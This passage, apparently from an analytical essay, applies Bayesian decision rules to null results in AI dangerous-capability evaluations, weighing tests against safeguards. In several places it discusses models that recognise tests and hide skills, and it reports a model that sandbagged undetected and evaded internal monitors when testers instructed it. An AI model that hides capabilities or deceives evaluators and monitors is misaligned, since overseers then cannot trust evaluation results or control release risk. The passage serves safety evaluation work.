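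Adding more tests may not help, because a model that recognises them all as tests may respond to them all in the same way. Ten tests would lower the minimum ratio from 0.18 to 0.07 if each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a model that hides the skill, but the ratio would stay at 0.18 if the model responded to all ten in the same way. Kaur makes this argument with information theory in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If everything the evaluators observe depends on one strategy that the model adopts when it infers it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

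The other way to lower the minimum is to show that fewer than 20% of capable models would hide the skill. The Redwood post suggested checking whether a model can work out sandbagging strategies at all, and judged that models at the time barely could. That defence is now weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models can already tell evaluations from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

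Testers had instructed the model to hide, so OpenAI's result is evidence about the detection rate but shows little about how often Astra would hide unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions, which is a reason to lower the estimated share of hiders. But a few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

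A model's skill could also stay hidden without any scheming. Possible causes that Taylor and colleagues mention include shallow attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and training that removes open refusals but leaves quiet underperformance. So even someone who thinks models don't scheme has some reason to put the share above zero.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. Case 1 uses the small budget, and Case 3 uses a 10% prior and a test that never misses the capability in a cooperative model.

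| Case | Input | Range | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior | 30% to 70% | 25% to 64% |
| 1 | Set-up works | 70% to 99% | 45% to 43% |
| 1 | Budget suffices | 10% to 90% | 48% to 25% |
| 1 | Success per attempt | 10% to 60% | 47% to 42% |
| 2 | Prior | 2% to 30% | 0.2% to 4.0% |
| 2 | Either one of the two steps | 80% to 99% | 2.6% to 0.7% |
| 3 | Prior | 2% to 30% | 0.4% to 7.2% |
| 3 | Share of capable models that hide | 5% to 50% | 0.5% to 4.8% |
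| 3 | Share of hiders caught | 0% to 90% | 2.2% to 0.2% |
| 3 | Sensitivity on other models | 70% to 100% | 4.5% to 2.0% |

In every case, varying the prior changes the posterior more than varying any other input. This depends partly on the ranges used, which are also guesses, but people disagree widely about priors, and trends can easily support values that far apart. Evaluators who publish only a posterior therefore omit the number their readers are most likely to dispute.

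The budget matters most in Case 1 because it is the weakest step of the test. Sensitivity is the product of the steps' probabilities, so it can't exceed the smallest of them, and improving any other step has little effect until the evaluator increases the budget. Raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 lowers the posterior by less than two points at the small budget and by nine points at the large one.

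Barrett and colleagues recommend ranking doubts about a safety case by how much they affect confidence in the conclusion, how likely they are to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve them. In Case 1, the set-up has only a modest effect on the posterior, but running a positive control through it may take an afternoon, while a larger budget costs more on every run. An evaluator could sensibly check the set-up first, especially as a broken tool would waste the larger budget.

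### Whether invented numbers give false precision

A critic might object that a posterior of 44% looks scientific even though most of the inputs are made up. *Safety case template for frontier AI* avoids a numerical risk threshold for much the same reason. Barrett and colleagues tried to put numbers on part of their template and found it hard to do credibly. They also found that the method is biased against thorough arguments. A more thorough argument usually has more steps, and each step adds some doubt, so multiplying the probabilities tends to give it a lower score.

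That is a good reason not to compare two developers by their calculated sensitivities, since a developer who lists twelve possible faults may have a better test than one who lists three. It is a weaker objection to using the calculation within one evaluation, because leaving a fault off the list does not make the test more sensitive.

Using ranges for the inputs addresses much of the remaining uncertainty. In Case 1, suppose the chance that the set-up works is 80% to 95%, the chance that the budget suffices is 15% to 50%, and the success rate per attempt is 15% to 45%. The sensitivity is then between 7% and 45%, and a 50% prior falls to between 35% and 48%. If the prior could also be anything from 30% to 70%, the posterior is between 19% and 69%. That range is very wide, but all of it is above 5%, so a decision-maker who wants the risk below 5% doesn't need to narrow it.

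Case 2 is less robust. If each step has a 90% to 98% chance of being right and the prior is between 5% and 20%, the posterior is between 0.2% and 4.5%. For someone who wants it below about 1%, these inputs don't show whether it is low enough. It is more useful here to report the sensitivity the test needs to bring the posterior odds down to 1 to 100, which is 81% if the prior is 5%, 91% if it is 10% and 96% if it is 20%. Critics can then say which of these requirements they think the test fails to meet, without accepting anyone's point estimate.

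Barrett and colleagues propose making such estimates more reproducible by having several language models act as a panel of experts. Other people could then rerun the panel and read its reasoning, which they can't easily do with a committee. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and models that share training data may share mistakes. It seems safer to have outsiders look for faults, as Barrett and colleagues also recommend. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One reviewer attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

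A developer who releases a model after a null result is acting as if the probability of danger is low enough, even if the developer refuses to put a number on it.

### A rule for deciding

How low is low enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Proceeding is a mistake if the model has the capability, and delaying is a mistake if it does not. Proceeding has the lower expected cost when:

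P(C | N) × cost of a missed danger ≤ P(not C | N) × cost of a needless delay

Let L be the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a needless delay. Rearranging gives:

proceed if posterior odds ≤ 1/L

Kaur derives the same rule for red-teaming. Manufacturers face a similar choice when they decide whether to approve a production process that may not meet its specification. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives an equivalent rule from the costs of false acceptance and false rejection. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) states the rule as a limit on the probability of failure, which is 1/(1 + L) in the notation used here.

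If a missed danger is 100 times as costly as a needless delay, the posterior odds must be at most 0.01, a probability of just under 1%. None of the three cases passes:

| Case | Posterior | Posterior odds | Largest L at which to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, small budget | 44% | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 1, large budget | 25% | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.011 | 92 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.020 | 50 |

Case 2 narrowly fails because its sensitivity is 90.25% and it needs 91%. It would pass if both steps were 95.4% likely to be right instead of 95%. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within half a percentage point, so a careful evaluator would call Case 2 undecided at L = 100.

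A developer can also use the rule before running a test to check whether a null result could justify proceeding. The likelihood ratio of that result must be at most 1/(L × prior odds). With L = 100 and a 50% prior, that is 0.01, so the test needs a sensitivity of at least 99%. In Case 1, the test falls far short of this with either budget. The developer should delay without the test and after either result, so the test cannot change the decision, although it may still be worth running to learn how fast models are improving.

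### Disagreements about L

Setting L requires a value judgment. The cyber template calls the acceptable level of risk a normative question, and assumes that someone outside the safety case has already answered it, taking the benefits of AI into account. People can also disagree about L for factual reasons. The cost of a missed danger is an expected cost, because a model may have a dangerous capability that nobody uses. Suppose a delay costs $50 million and an attack would do $50 billion of damage. Someone who thinks a released model with the capability has a 10% chance of causing such an attack should set L at 100. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should set L at 10, and would accept the null result in Case 3 as well as the one in Case 2.

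L should include only the damage that a delay would prevent. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model anyway, a delay prevents less damage, so L is lower. This argument is convenient for developers, and if they all rely on it, each can cite the others to justify a release it could not otherwise justify.

L is higher when a mistake is hard to reverse, as it is once a model's weights are public. The same 1.1% posterior could therefore justify a limited release to known customers but not publishing the weights.

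Stated standards often imply a value of L. Requiring 95% confidence that a model is safe sets L at 19, and Barrett and colleagues think even 95% may easily be too low for high-risk systems. Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions behind the evaluations hold "with very high probability". They don't give a figure, but the demand makes sense only if a missed danger would be far worse than a delay.

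At very high values of L, tests cannot justify release. If a missed danger is a million times as bad as a delay, release at a 10% prior requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.00001. No evaluator could show that a test misses so few capable models, since even a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed fault would make the ratio too high. Someone who weighs the harms this way needs safeguards that work even if the model has the capability, or a much lower prior.

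### Better tests or stronger safeguards

Besides releasing a model as it is or delaying it, developers can add safeguards, which reduce the harm from a missed danger. If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, L falls from 100 to 10, and Cases 2 and 3 both pass. Safeguards have their own downsides, though, which the developer bears even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Suppose safeguards cost a fifth as much as a needless delay. The table gives the expected cost of each option at L = 100, counting a needless delay as 1:

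| Case | Release as it is | Release with safeguards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, small budget | 43.7 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| 1, large budget | 24.6 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

With these costs, safeguards are the best option when the probability of danger is between about 0.2% and 7%. In Case 2, releasing the model without them would be justified only if sensitivity were about 98%. To support that figure, the evaluator would need 149 positive controls without a miss, which would probably cost more than adding the safeguards.

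In Case 1, a better test could be worth the money, because a sensitivity of about 92% would make release with safeguards better than delay. A larger budget alone would not achieve this, since a 10% chance of a broken set-up keeps the sensitivity below 90%. The test would just reach 92% with ten attempts, a set-up that is 98% likely to work and a budget that is 97% likely to suffice.

OpenAI has recently relied more on safeguards than on ruling out capabilities. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company treats all three models in that family as having High capability in cybersecurity and biology, and has matched its safeguards to that assumption. OpenAI still relies on a negative finding for AI self-improvement, where it reports that none of the three reaches High. Before classifying Astra, OpenAI imposed stricter controls, including encrypting saved versions of the model and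 monitoring that alerts staff who can stop its work. It later concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and released it with stronger protections.

This approach avoids relying on a weak null result, but safeguards can fail for the same reason as the test. In Case 3, the only capable models that pass are those that hide the skill, and a model that can deceive an evaluator may also be able to deceive a monitor. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. If safeguards would prevent only 50% of the harm from a model that conceals its abilities, releasing with safeguards in Case 3 has an expected loss of 1.18, and delay becomes the better choice at 0.98. Restrictions on who may use the model don't depend on its honesty, so they remain useful against human misuse even when the evaluator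 suspects sandbagging.
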